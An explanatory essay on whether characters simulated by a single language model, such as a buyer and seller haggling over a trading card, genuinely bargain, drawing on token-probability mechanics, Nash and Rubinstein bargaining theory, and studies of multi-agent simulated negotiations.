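# Simulated personas inside a language model negotiating with each other

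## Two places where bargaining might happen: the text and the weights

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given the opening of a story, it can write the rest, including the dialogue. If the characters want different things, the model can write a negotiation in which one names a price, another refuses it, and they eventually agree or give up. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) note in *Is this the real life?* that researchers already use simulated conversations to model human behaviour, measure the social skills of language models and make training data for chatbots. One network can produce every side of a simulated negotiation, which makes it unclear who, if anyone, is bargaining with whom.

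Suppose a user asks a chat model for a short scene at a flea market. Bev is selling a trading card and will take no less than $20. Owen wants the card and will pay no more than $40. Neither knows the other's limit. The model writes this (an invented example):

> Bev put the card down between them. "Forty-five," she said. Owen tilted it to the light and found a soft corner. He said fifteen. She told him she'd sooner keep it than sell it for fifteen, but she could do thirty-five. Owen said a stall by the door had one just like it, and that he'd go to twenty-five. Bev said thirty. He said twenty-eight and got his wallet out, and she slid the card across.

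Everything in that passage came from one model, Bev's refusal as much as Owen's soft corner.

### From the request to the price

The model writes the scene one token at a time, using tokens such as words, parts of words and punctuation marks. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes its job as repeatedly predicting which tokens are likely to come next in a given sequence. That sequence, called the context, here contains the user's request, including both limits, and the scene so far. The model computes P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens before it. A program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the context and runs the network again. As Jurafsky and Martin (2026) stress in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, the model's input therefore includes its own earlier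 output along with the prompt. Once "Forty-five" is in the context, it affects the probabilities of the tokens in the rest of the haggle.

The network gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. A fixed formula then converts the logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of the exponentials of all of them. Suppose the text so far is "He said twenty-" and there are only three candidates for the next token: "eight" with a logit of 2, "six" with 1 and "nine" with 0. Their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 5 to all three would change nothing, while adding 1 to "six" alone would make it as likely as "eight".

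The weights are the numbers inside the network that determine how it turns a context into logits. Training sets them, and they stay the same during a conversation. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a prompt changes only the context and the activations (the intermediate values the network computes on its way to the logits). The facts of the haggle, such as the $20 and the $40, are in the context because the user typed them. If the user deleted those figures from the request, nothing would record that Bev had a limit. The weights supply the general knowledge that sellers open high, that buyers look for damage, and that a man with his wallet out is about to pay.

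Bev and Owen are personas, the word Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) use in *The Persona Selection Model* for characters that a model learns to simulate from its training text. A persona can be much simpler than Bev, with only a viewpoint, an aim and a manner of speaking. In their example, Linda asks her ex-colleague David for a job reference, unaware that he is after the same job. Continuing that story well requires some representation of what David wants. Marks and colleagues think it makes perfect sense to talk about David's goals, but they are much more doubtful about talking about the goals of the network that generates him. Shanahan and colleagues also distinguish a simulator from the characters it generates. They hold that the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals at all, though they were writing mainly about models with no training beyond text prediction.

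One more persona is involved in the card sale without appearing in it. The user addressed the request to the Assistant, the default character that a chat model voices when it answers people. Developers shape that character in post-training, the training that follows the initial stage of text prediction. (The persona selection model is the hypothesis that post-training mostly picks out and refines one of the characters the model could already simulate.)

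### What bargaining needs

Economists have several definitions of bargaining, and the loosest are too broad to help with a case like this. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, defines a two-person bargaining situation as one in which two individuals can collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way. Rubinstein and his co-authors object in a survey chapter that this would cover nearly all human interaction. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, adds that the parties have a common interest in cooperating but opposed interests over exactly how. Bargaining is then any process through which they try to reach agreement, typically by making offers and counter-offers. Muthoo's example has the same structure as the trading card case, but with larger numbers: an owner will sell a house for £50,000 or more, and a buyer values it at £70,000.

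The criteria for bargaining should be stricter with text, because a model can have any character say "my final offer". Bargaining needs at least two parties whose aims partly conflict. Bev and Owen, for example, would both rather trade than not, but they disagree about the price. The parties have to make each other offers, and each has to be able to refuse. Nash builds the ability to refuse into the case he analyses by assuming that neither individual can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. There must also be some outcome that each party gets if they never agree. Finally, an acceptance has to settle something. When Bev slides the card across, it becomes Owen's, and the story is inconsistent if she goes on quoting prices for it.

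A party's reservation price is the worst price it would still accept. Bev's is $20, the least she will take, and Owen's is $40, the most he will pay. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale, and the $20 gap is the surplus they are dividing. At $28, Bev gets $8 of it and Owen gets $12. If Bev needed at least $40 and Owen would pay at most $20, no price would suit them both.

The disagreement point is what each party gets if there is no deal. Here, Bev keeps the card and Owen keeps his money. Reservation prices depend on this point. If the stall by the door really does have an equally good card for $32, Owen has no reason to pay Bev more than that, even if he was prepared to before. Muthoo calls an alternative like this an outside option. Owen brings it up in the scene because it is harder to get a high price from a buyer who has a better alternative. The request never mentioned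 another card, so it is unclear whether one exists.

Nash also worked out where two bargainers should end up if they are rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. His solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, each measured from the disagreement point. If Bev and Owen value money dollar for dollar, the product is (price − 20) × (40 − price). It peaks at a price of $30, where each gains $10 and the product is 100. At the written price of $28, the product is 96.

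If Bev and Owen were real people, we would look for something about them that explained the missing $2. Muthoo's analysis suggests that Bev might be more impatient than Owen, or more afraid that the talks will collapse. The simulated scene could include such traits too, but Bev's impatience would lower the price only by changing the token probabilities. Owen's last offer was $28 because the model gave "eight" a 67 per cent probability and then sampled it. That probability came from the context and the weights.

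### Three ways to stage a negotiation

The card scene is an example of script mode. Zhou and colleagues use this label for simulations in which one model, with access to every character's private information, writes the whole interaction from a third-person point of view. The model therefore has Owen's $40 in its context whenever it writes a line for Bev, even if the request stipulates that she doesn't know the figure and the model writes her accordingly.

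In agents mode, each character has a separate context containing only what that character should know. Zhou and colleagues describe a person selling an antique chair for $100 on a patio. Both characters' contexts describe the patio and the asking price, but only the buyer's includes the goal of getting the chair for $80. The characters take turns speaking in the first person. To convert the card sale to this mode, one would put Bev's instructions and her $20 in one context and Owen's instructions and his $40 in another, and have a program copy each new line of dialogue into the other context.

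Junprung (2023) set up a nearly identical sale, of a Pokémon card, in *Exploring the Intersection of Large Language Models and Agent-Based Modeling*. The seller's instructions were to get at least $20, and the buyer's were to get the lowest possible price and be rude about it. Each set of instructions went into a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation that tells the model what part to play. One chat model, OpenAI's older gpt-3.5-turbo, played both characters. Two "agents" can therefore be the same weights running on two different texts, and the characters have private information only because the experimenter leaves it out of the other's text.

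Characters may also appear without anyone asking for them. Reasoning models write a working text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue that these traces often resemble a conversation among people with different expertise and temperaments. They call this conversation within a single model's output a society of thought.

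A collector might ask a reasoning model what to offer for a card like Bev's. The trace might contain a proposal of $30, an objection that the corner is soft, a reply that sellers expect some haggling anyway, and a lower offer of $25. The exchange takes place in one context, as in script mode. But the voices have no names or instructions, and they have no reservation prices unless the trace supplies some. It is far less obvious than with Bev and Owen that they have anything to trade.

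### Parties in the text and parts of the network

In all three setups, the potential bargainers exist in the text. Shard theory, a research programme about how training gives rise to values, instead places negotiation inside the network. In an overview of the theory, Udell and Noosphere89 describe shards as learned computations that become active in certain contexts and steer behaviour, and suggest that some are sophisticated enough to be "well-modeled as playing negotiation games with each other". Readers can't check for negotiation between shards just by looking, but they can read simulated bargaining, and may be tempted to take it as a glimpse of what happens inside the network.

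But Bev is very different from a piece of the network. The text gives Bev a name, a limit and a card. A subcomponent is a part of the network that pushes the output one way, such as a circuit (a group of connected units that do a job together) or a direction in the activations. Perhaps some subcomponent raises the logits of low numbers whenever a buyer is speaking. That subcomponent would not be Owen, because it would presumably do the same for buyers in other stories, and Owen's lines would also depend on many other subcomponents, most of which probably help produce Bev's lines too.

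The card sale raises two questions. The first is whether the written exchange is bargaining. That depends on whether Bev and Owen meet the conditions above, and in particular on whether Bev can refuse in any sense that matters when the same model writes both her refusal and Owen's reply. The second is whether the exchange shows anything about the weights. That depends on what happens inside the network while it produces the scene, and reading the scene more closely won't be enough to find out. If shards do negotiate, they presumably also do so while the model is writing a recipe. A model might also write an excellent haggle with nothing inside it that resembles an offer.

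## How one model writes every side of a negotiation

The model wrote the card scene as a story, with the offers included in the narration. Most experiments instead use a transcript that starts each line with the speaker's name, which makes it easier to follow how one character's offer leads to the other's answer.

### One offer and its answer

Suppose the context begins by describing two characters, Bev, who won't sell for less than $20, and Owen, who won't pay more than $40. It then shows the negotiation so far, in which Bev has asked for $45 and Owen has offered $15, and ends with the label "Bev:". The text after a speaker's name in a transcript is nearly always something that speaker says, so the model gives high probabilities to words that a seller in Bev's position might use.

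If Bev's line begins "I could do", a price is very likely to come next. It might be thirty-five, as in the original scene, or twenty-five, and whichever the program draws becomes her offer.

After Bev's offer comes a line break and the label "Owen:". In script mode the model usually writes that label itself, though it could write "Bev:" again and have her speak twice in a row. In other setups a program stops the model at the end of Bev's line, then either adds the label or switches to Owen's context. The network reads Bev's line when it computes the first token of Owen's reply. No separate process plays Owen while the model writes Bev's line, although the network may well represent what he wants in order to write it.

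The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the text before it. Suppose Bev has offered $25, and "Deal" has a 40 per cent chance of being Owen's first word. If the next token has a 90 per cent chance of being a full stop, and the one after that has a 95 per cent chance of being a line break, the reply "Deal." has a probability of 0.40 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 34 per cent. Owen could also accept by saying "Go on, then" or "All right, twenty-five", so his overall chance of accepting is the sum of the probabilities of every reply that means yes. The invented figures below show how that chance might vary with Bev's price.

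| Owen's next line | If Bev says $25 | If Bev says $35 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | 60% | 15% |
| Makes a counter-offer | 35% | 70% |
| Walks away | 5% | 15% |

The two contexts differ only in the price. Both prices are below Owen's limit of $40, so a rule that accepted any price within his limit would treat them the same. The sampling procedure contains no such rule. If the model keeps Owen to his limit, it is because its weights make him unlikely to accept a higher price, and he may still sometimes accept one.

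Owen's chances also depend on how the model describes and writes Bev. If "twenty-five" has a 30 per cent chance of being her offer and "thirty-five" has 70 per cent, the chance of a deal on the next line is 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.15, or 28.5 per cent. Now suppose the user adds that Bev has to sell before the market closes, and this raises "twenty-five" to 80 per cent. The chance of a deal goes up to 51 per cent, though nobody has touched Owen's description. (In script mode the model would also have Bev's hurry in its context when writing Owen's line, which might change the figures in the table as well.)

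Junprung tried different wordings in his simulated card sale. When told to sell for over $20, the seller opened at $50 and settled for $25. When told to sell for *around* $20, the seller settled for $17. When the seller wanted over $20 and the buyer wanted to pay under $20, they made no deal. He reports one outcome for each wording, so luck may explain some of the $8 difference.

### Where the characters' state is kept

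Bev's offers, like her limit, exist only in the context, whereas a human negotiator remembers what she offered after she leaves the table. Anything Bev has decided but not said exists only if some text records or implies it.

The network computes activations for every token in the transcript and can use them when it processes later tokens. They might represent that Owen is getting impatient, or even what he is likely to offer next. Software usually keeps some of them in memory, in the key-value cache, to avoid computing them again. But the text and the weights determine the activations. If a program discards the cache and runs the same network on the same text, it takes longer but gets the same values, apart from small rounding differences.

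Throwing away text, however, can change how the characters respond. Suppose a program trims the transcript to save space and cuts the line in which Owen mentioned the stall by the door. If it then recomputes the activations from what remains, Bev can no longer respond to the threat of a rival seller. The model might still guess that Owen had said something persuasive if Bev dropped her price by $10 right after he spoke. In agents mode, a program could cut the line from Bev's context but leave it in Owen's, so the two characters would be working from different histories of the same negotiation. Information can also be lost when a reasoning model writes a plan in its trace and the program deletes the trace after each turn. On the next turn, the model can only infer the plan from the spoken lines.

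The text also leaves many things undecided. Owen's claim about the stall might be true or a bluff. If the user has the model continue the scene twice from that point, the stall may exist in one version and not in the other.

Junprung simulated a murder mystery on a cruise ship, in which a captain questions five passengers. His program joined the passengers' answers into a single log and gave it to the captain before each new question. He found that without the log, the captain often strayed off topic. But keeping everything makes the prompt longer with every turn. The card sales ended at between 369 and 522 tokens and the mystery took 1,734, while the model he used could read at most 4,096. Current models can read far more, but in a long negotiation with many characters, someone still eventually has to decide what to cut.

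### Prompting one model for several voices

A user can ask for a scene and leave the rest to the model, as in the flea market example. Researchers have tried more structured methods, partly to keep the voices distinct and partly because a discussion between several voices sometimes produces better answers.

*Unleashing Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2023) introduced Solo Performance Prompting, in which a model picks characters and writes their discussion in one context. The prompt contains a general instruction and two worked examples. In one example, a poet, a computer scientist and a ten-year-old help the Assistant write a poem about quantum computers, and the Assistant replaces a line because the child doesn't know the word "perplex". Given a new task, the model first lists the participants, led by the Assistant. Each of the others makes an opening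 remark, then the Assistant drafts an answer. The others criticise it until they are satisfied, and the model writes "Finish collaboration!" and gives the final version.

With GPT-4, this procedure worked better than asking for the answer directly. When the task was to write a story that included the answers to ten trivia questions, the stories contained 84.7 per cent of the right answers, compared with 77.0 per cent for an ordinary prompt. On logic puzzles, accuracy rose from 57.7 to 68.3 per cent, though a prompt to reason step by step already reached 65.8. The participants all want the same thing, so they aren't bargaining, but one could use the same procedure with a buyer and a seller who trade offers until they agree. Wang and colleagues also found that a name was enough to establish an expert, and that writing a profile for each participant made the scores slightly worse. A seller would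 need more than a name, because the prompt has to include her reservation price.

When all the characters share a context, the labels have to show who said what. *Persona State Management in a Large Language Model Session* (Phoenix, 2025) proposes marking the text more heavily, by having the model put everything each persona says inside that persona's own XML-style tag. Phoenix suggests that the tags could direct the model's attention (the mechanism by which it weighs earlier tokens) towards earlier text with the same tag. Owen's next line would then draw more on his previous lines. This guess is plausible, and researchers could check it by comparing attention with and without the tags. The tags also make it easy for a program to pick out each character's lines and detect if one is missing.

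*SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) describes a system for generating long conversations between a "client", who has an invented persona and a problem, and a "responder". Each character has a separate context, but both contexts are built from one shared history of who said what. Before each turn, a program copies this history for the character about to speak and changes only the speaker labels, marking that character's lines SELF and the other's PARTNER. If Bev asked for $35 and Owen offered $25, Bev's copy labels the $35 SELF and the $25 PARTNER, and Owen's copy reverses the labels. Each character also has its own instructions, as is usual in agents mode.

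The relabelling accounts for how developers train chat models. The training conversations have two slots, one for the user and one for the assistant, and the model learns to write what belongs in the assistant's slot. If two characters share a transcript with fixed labels, at least one of them will have its own past lines in the user's slot. Luo and Laban suspect that this makes a model confuse its partner's lines with its own.

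### When separate speakers can reproduce a script

Luo and Laban also prove that if one model can write a dialogue in a single pass, a pipeline with separate settings for each role can produce the same dialogue with exactly the same probability.

A configuration λ consists of the weights, the sampling settings and the prompt. A one-shot script uses the same configuration throughout. If the turns are x₁ to x_T, the probability of the whole dialogue is the product, over all turns t, of P(x_t | x₁ … x_{t−1}; λ). A per-role pipeline uses λ_A whenever one character speaks and λ_B whenever the other does. If λ_A and λ_B both equal λ, every factor in the product is the same as in the one-shot script, so every possible dialogue has the same probability under both methods.

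With the invented figures from earlier, a single script has an 18 per cent chance (0.30 × 0.60) of containing an offer of $25 from Bev followed by Owen's acceptance. The chance is the same if a program stops the model after Bev's offer, then calls it again with the same prompt and the transcript so far to get Owen's answer.

A pipeline copies a script exactly only if both characters have the same weights, sampling settings and prompt, and are given the same plain transcript. Bev's prompt would therefore have to include Owen's $40, and Owen's would have to include her $20, so neither character would have the private information that was probably the reason for separating them. SPASM's relabelling breaks the transcript condition, because the model then predicts from a different text.

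Luo and Laban also say that the per-role method *strictly* contains the one-shot method, meaning that it can also do things the one-shot method cannot. Their proof doesn't establish this, but it's easy to believe, since a per-role pipeline could, for example, write Bev's lines at a low temperature (a sampling setting that makes likely tokens even likelier) and Owen's at a high one. Luo and Laban acknowledge that none of this shows which method writes better dialogue. It does suggest that to tell how separate two characters are, one has to look at the text each call to the model includes rather than count the calls.

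### Roles that merge, swap or go missing

Even with separate contexts, one character can start acting like the other. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,500 conversations between AI agents, mostly between customers and sellers in hotel bookings, car sales and supply contracts. Each agent had its own instructions, tools and private definition of a good outcome, and the agents shared only their messages. Yet one agent often dropped its role and took on the other's, which the researchers call echoing. In one hotel booking, the customer began to talk like the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent then accepted.

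Depending on the model, echoing occurred in 5 to 70 per cent of completed sales conversations. It was more common among customers than sellers and began around the eighth turn on average. About 93 per cent of all the conversations ended in a completed transaction, so a researcher who only counted deals would have missed the echoing. This is a serious problem for studies of bargaining, because a buyer who starts arguing for the seller may still agree on a price, but that price is a poor guide to what two opposed parties would have settled on.

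More reasoning barely reduced echoing. Reasoning models echoed in about 33 per cent of conversations at low, medium and high effort, compared with 38 per cent for models without reasoning. Explicit instructions to represent only the customer's interests didn't reliably prevent it either, and Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64 to 73 per cent of conversations whatever the prompt. Making each reply begin with a short statement of the speaker's role helped most, lowering the rate to about 9 per cent. But Shekkizhar and colleagues could test this only on GPT and Claude Sonnet models, not on the Gemini models, which included the model that echoed most often. They used GPT-4o to detect echoing, and its labels matched those of human reviewers 91 per cent of the time. GPT-5, the most recent model in the study, echoed in only 2 to 10 per cent of conversations depending on the setting, so the higher figures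 may not apply to the models of 2026.

Luo and Laban's relabelled histories did even better on their own test. They paired three models in all nine combinations of client and responder. With an ordinary shared history, human annotators found echoing in 9 to 82 per cent of a sample of conversations, depending on the pair. In one example, a client who had come for help with her finances asked the responder whether he had considered making a budget. With SELF and PARTNER labels, the annotators found no echoing at all, but it isn't clear whether they checked every relabelled conversation. According to the text they did, but according to a table caption they checked only those that an automatic judge had flagged. The conversations were also requests for advice rather than negotiations.

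I would expect relabelling to help with bargaining too, but probably not to solve the problem.

Shekkizhar and colleagues gave each agent its own version of the conversation history, but the agents still echoed. Luo and Laban offer two further explanations as hypotheses. The first is that post-training rewards a model for being helpful and giving advice, so a model playing a customer or client may slip back into the Assistant's manner. The second is that once one character slips, its line stays in the context and makes similar lines from both characters more likely.

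There is some independent support for the first of these. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, found that models trained as assistants do a poor job of simulating users, and that better assistants do it worse. This sits awkwardly with GPT-5's low echoing rate, although a model can stay in role as a customer without sounding much like a real one. (A character can also keep its role but give up an opinion it was supposed to hold, which is a separate problem.)

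The rate of role reversal depends heavily on the task and on how researchers count. *MEDAL* (2025) used models to generate casual conversations in six languages, and an automatic check flagged 4.68 per cent of them because the simulated user had taken over the chatbot's role. This happened more often when GPT-4o-mini played the user. GPT-4o-mini was also the worst client in Luo and Laban's test, with echoing rates of 57 to 82 per cent.

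Characters can also disappear, especially when there are more than two. Penzo, Guerini and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Stop the Multi-Party! On Generating Synthetic Written Multi-Party Conversations with Constraints*, had small open models write debates among four to six people. A model either wrote the whole debate in one pass or chose a speaker and wrote a message one turn at a time, with everything in a shared context. Each model wrote 102,600 debates with each method. In one pass, Qwen2.5 produced the right number of speakers in only 39 per cent of debates and Llama 3.1 in 30 per cent. Turn by turn, the rates were over 99 per cent and over 97 per cent.

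Some listed speakers never said anything. Every speaker contributed in 85 per cent of Qwen2.5's one-pass debates and 90 per cent of its turn-by-turn debates, but these figures seem to count badly formatted output as a failure. If that output is excluded, roughly 7 per cent of the one-pass debates and 9 per cent of the turn-by-turn debates had a silent speaker. For Llama 3.1, the same calculation shows a drop from about 8 to 2 per cent. Writing one turn at a time therefore corrected the number of speakers for both models, but only Llama 3.1 became better at making sure they all spoke.

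Wang and colleagues also tested a variant of Solo Performance Prompting that allowed only the Assistant and a generic "Expert". GPT-4 sometimes wrote the Expert's opening remarks and then stopped, as if a user were going to reply. This ruined 37 of 50 runs of a word-guessing game. Removing a standard instruction that described the model as an AI assistant reduced the number to 4, but on logic puzzles the same change slightly increased early stops, from 11 to 15 out of 200 runs. The researchers never saw the problem when the model chose its own characters.

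## When an exchange of offers between characters counts as bargaining

Suppose the user had asked for a flea market scene that ends with Bev selling the card for $28. The model could have written the same dialogue, including the refusals and the talk about the card's soft corner. But nothing Bev said would have affected the price, because the request had already fixed it. If the user then raised Bev's minimum from $20 to $35, she would probably still sell for $28.

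The original request gave only the two limits and left the ending open. Raising Bev's limit to $35 in that request should push the price to at least $35, and raising it to $45 should leave her and Owen without a deal. Someone who read the two finished scenes couldn't tell which request had produced which without changing the requests and running the model again.

### Changing the stakes and running it again

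One counterfactual test of whether characters are bargaining is to change a single quantity that gives a party a reason to act differently, such as its limit, its fallback or the cost of waiting, and leave the rest of the prompt alone. The negotiation has to be generated many times with each version of the prompt, since single runs differ by chance. If the characters are bargaining, their offers, refusals and final prices should shift in the direction that the change gives them reason to shift. If the dialogue only sounds like haggling, these would stay much the same.

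Each test should change only one thing. Putting Bev in a hurry is informative only if the range of prices that suits both sides stays the same. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a set of simulated price negotiations for evaluating language models, uses a controlled design to separate a response to time pressure from a response to an easier or harder range of prices. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, has models negotiate with each other rather than with people, so that people adapting to a model can't affect the results. It's also worth testing changes that should make no difference, such as pricing the card in cents.

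An exchange can count as bargaining even if the characters bargain badly. People are still bargaining when they settle on prices that economic theory doesn't predict, as they often do. But theory helps work out which way a price should move, and roughly how far.

### What theory predicts for the card

Nash's solution for the card sale is $30, the price that maximizes the product of the two gains, (p − 20)(40 − p). Nash showed that maximizing this product is the only rule that meets four conditions: the parties leave no mutual gain unclaimed, parties in identical positions do equally well, the units for measuring each side's gains don't matter, and removing deals they wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the one they choose. None of these conditions involves an offer or a refusal, so the solution gives the price without explaining how Bev and Owen reach it.

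Rubinstein's 1982 model adds a procedure in which the parties take turns making offers, and whoever receives an offer either accepts it or rejects it and makes the next one. Gains lose value with delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, a gain in the next round is worth 90 per cent of the same gain in this one.

Suppose Bev and Owen both have discount factors of 0.9 and know each other's limits, and Bev makes the first offer. Let x be how much of the $20 surplus the person making the offer can get. If Owen turns Bev down, he makes the next offer and gets x, but a round later, so it is worth only 0.9x to him now. Bev therefore has to leave him 0.9x and can keep the rest, so x = 20 − 0.9x, which gives x = 20/1.9, or about $10.53. She asks for $30.53 and Owen accepts at once. If Owen had made the first offer, the price would have been $29.47.

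*LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) gives the general formula as p = c + (v − c)(1 − δ_b)/(1 − δ_sδ_b), where c and v are the seller's and buyer's limits, δ_s and δ_b are their discount factors, and the seller makes the first offer. When both factors are close to 1, the price is close to $30. This is why *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) can describe Rubinstein as deriving essentially the same solution as Nash by a different route.

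Unequal patience has a larger effect on the price. If Bev's discount factor fell to 0.8 and Owen's stayed at 0.9, the price would be $27.14. A factor of about 0.83 for Bev would give the original scene's price of $28. A single price is therefore very weak evidence of bargaining, because almost any price can be matched afterward by choosing some level of impatience.

### An outside buyer at $34

Now suppose a stranger offers Bev $34 for the card, and Owen knows that the offer is real. *PieArena* (2026), which ranks models by how well they negotiate, uses the standard term for such a fallback, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. It counts an outcome as a possible agreement only if the outcome beats every party's best alternative. Bev and Owen can therefore agree only on a price between $34 and $40.

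In Nash's formula, the $34 replaces the $20. The product (p − 34)(40 − p) peaks at $37, which splits the remaining $6 equally.

Alternating offers give a lower price: $34 if Owen opens and $34.60 if Bev does. On his turn, Owen has to offer Bev $34 or she will go to the stranger, but he has no reason to offer more. If Bev opens, Owen knows he can refuse and get the card for $34 in the next round. That would gain him $6, worth $5.40 to him now, so Bev can ask for $34.60.

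Economists call this the outside-option principle. An alternative affects the deal only if it is better than what the party would have got from bargaining, in which case it sets a floor. A $25 offer from the stranger would change nothing, since Bev can already expect about $30 from Owen. Under Nash's formula, though, that offer would still raise the price.

| Bev's fallback | Nash's solution | Alternating offers, Bev opening |
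|---|---|---|
| Keep the card (worth $20 to her) | $30.00 | $30.53 |
| Sell to a stranger for $25 | $32.50 | $30.53 |
| Sell to a stranger for $34 | $37.00 | $34.60 |

The answers differ because they assume different things about how Bev would end up with the stranger. With alternating offers, she goes to the stranger only if she chooses to. Once Owen matches the $34, she would gain nothing by leaving, so she can't use the threat to get much more. Nash's formula suits talks that might collapse against both parties' wishes. Suppose neither minds waiting, but each refusal carries a 10 per cent risk that Owen's lift home leaves without warning. If it did, Owen would go without the card, while Bev would still get $34 from the stranger. The alternating-offers calculation now gives a price of about $37.16 if Bev makes the first offer.

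A prompt with only the line "Bev has another offer of $34" doesn't determine which case applies. A simulated Bev who sold to Owen for $35 or $37 would be responding sensibly to her fallback, but one who sold for $30 would not.

### What happens when experimenters change the limits

Several groups have run versions of this test, and the experiments below all appear to use agents mode. An early example, *Automated Social Science* (Manning, Zhu and Horton, 2024), describes a system in which GPT-4 designs social experiments and plays the people in them. The researchers entered only "two people bargaining over a mug". The system proposed varying the buyer's budget, the seller's minimum price and the seller's sentimental attachment to the mug. Nine budgets and nine minimum prices, all between $3 and $25, and five levels of attachment made 405 combinations, with one conversation for each. Separate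 instances of the model played the buyer and the seller. After each statement, another instance read the transcript and judged whether the conversation should continue, up to a limit of twenty statements.

The two sides made a deal in half of the conversations. Each extra dollar in the buyer's budget raised the chance of a deal by an average of 3.7 percentage points, and each extra dollar on the seller's minimum lowered it by an average of 3.5 points. Two people who traded exactly when the budget covered the minimum would make a deal in 45 of the 81 price combinations, or 56 per cent, and the same straight-line model fitted to their results would give about 4.0 points per dollar in each direction. The simulated pairs' results were therefore close to those of pairs who kept to their limits, although deals made when the budget was below the minimum could have partly offset missed deals in the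 averages.

Attachment had a smaller effect. Each step up the scale, such as from "moderate" to "high", reduced the chance of a deal by 2.5 percentage points, which was barely statistically significant. With the minimum price fixed, attachment shouldn't affect whether a deal is possible. Perhaps the attached sellers held out for more than their stated minimum, as such sellers tend to do in stories.

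Manning and colleagues compared the results of running the conversations with GPT-4's predictions of those results. Across this and three other experiments, GPT-4 predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects correctly, but its estimates were on average 13.2 times too large.

Deng and colleagues varied the buyer's maximum price and the seller's minimum price, each between $1,000 and $1,900, in sales between two instances of Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The agents could send each other only short messages, such as an offer or a rejection. They made a deal about 92 per cent of the time when the buyer's limit was above the seller's, and about 5 per cent of the time when it was below. These results came after the researchers added repeated reminders that the limit was absolute, because in earlier trials the agents had sometimes treated the minimum price as a target and compromised on it.

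*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) introduces NegotiationArena, a platform that includes a sale in which the seller values an object at 40 units of an invented currency and the buyer at 60. Most pairs of models agreed on a price below the midpoint of 50, and GPT-4 as buyer paid about 41 on average. A separate experiment with GPT-4 raised the buyer's valuation to around ten times the seller's cost. That buyer made a counter-offer above the asking price in 41 per cent of trials, compared with 11 per cent for an ordinary buyer, even though it should have accepted the asking price or tried to lower it.

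The higher limit clearly changed the offers, but to the buyer's disadvantage. A large number in a prompt could raise later numbers without any bargaining, so the test has to check the direction of a change as well as its size. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 had learned to meet the other side in the middle and did so even when the other side was asking for less. They also multiplied all the amounts in the sale by a constant, which shouldn't affect how the parties divide the surplus. As the amounts grew, the object sold for a smaller fraction of the buyer's money.

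Later models have also produced odd prices. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared several small OpenAI models with people in a sale where any price from $225,000 to $235,000 suited both sides. When buyers and sellers could exchange only numbers, every model buyer opened at $225,000. The people opened near the middle of that range and reliably settled at around $230,000, which is also Nash's solution if each side values every dollar equally.

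### Patience, deadlines and alternatives

Deng and colleagues tested the effect of patience in negotiations where both agents knew both price limits, as in Rubinstein's model. In one version, they told the agents to be patient. In the other, they told the seller that it was busy and wanted to close quickly, even at a slightly lower price, and changed the buyer's prompt in a similar way. The seller, which always made the first offer, took about 63 per cent of the surplus when both agents were patient and 78 per cent when both were impatient. In the card sale, those shares would mean prices of $32.60 and $35.60.

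This is fairly good evidence of bargaining. If the instructions had affected the price directly, the seller's should have lowered it and the buyer's should have raised it, so the two might have cancelled out. Instead, the seller gained, as Rubinstein's formula predicts when both sides dislike waiting and the seller goes first. The seller's share also stayed roughly constant as the buyer's limit rose from $2,000 to $2,900, which the formula predicts as well. The amounts are less convincing. The formula gives these shares only if the discount factors are about 0.59 for the patient agents and 0.28 for the impatient ones. Even the patient agents would then be quite impatient, since someone with a factor of 0.59 would rather have $6 now than $10 one round later.

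*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites a study of more than 25 million real negotiations on eBay, in which more patient buyers also paid less.

The largest set of simulated games is in *GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024), which covers more than 80,000 games between 13 models. In about 34,000 of them, the players divided a sum of money by alternating offers, with discount factors from 0.8 to 1. *GLEE* measures efficiency as the total value the players keep after losses from delay and failed deals. In Rubinstein's model with full information, the responder accepts the first offer, so no value is lost to delay. But when the language models knew each other's discount factors and could exchange only offers, a known limit of 12 rounds lowered efficiency by 3.7 percentage points compared with a long game of unknown length. Some pairs must therefore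 have wasted time or failed to agree.

Another 33,000 or so GLEE games were sales without discounting. Shapira and colleagues measured how often the players traded at a price that suited both when one existed, and didn't trade when the seller valued the product more than the buyer did. When the players didn't know each other's valuations, they did about 9 points better with ten rounds than with a single take-it-or-leave-it price, as one would expect if counter-offers helped them find a price both could accept.

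Fallbacks, the alternatives a party has if the deal fails, are harder to interpret. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated sales of goods such as cameras and drones under several market conditions. In one, the seller had a monopoly, which should weaken buyers by removing their alternatives. The buyers' scores, which combine the price they got with how closely the purchase matched what they wanted, fell in nine of ten comparisons, though several of the drops were small compared with the variation in the results.

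Deal rates also fell on average, by 3.3 points when the buyer wanted a single product and by 8.8 points when several were available. The second drop comes entirely from two Gemini 1.5 models, whose deal rates fell by more than 20 points. The three GPT models made at least as many deals as before. Oh and colleagues also tested newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but mainly to compare ways of prompting and training a buyer. A monopoly differs from an outside bid of a known size, so we can't tell from these results whether a simulated Bev would get $34.60 or $37.

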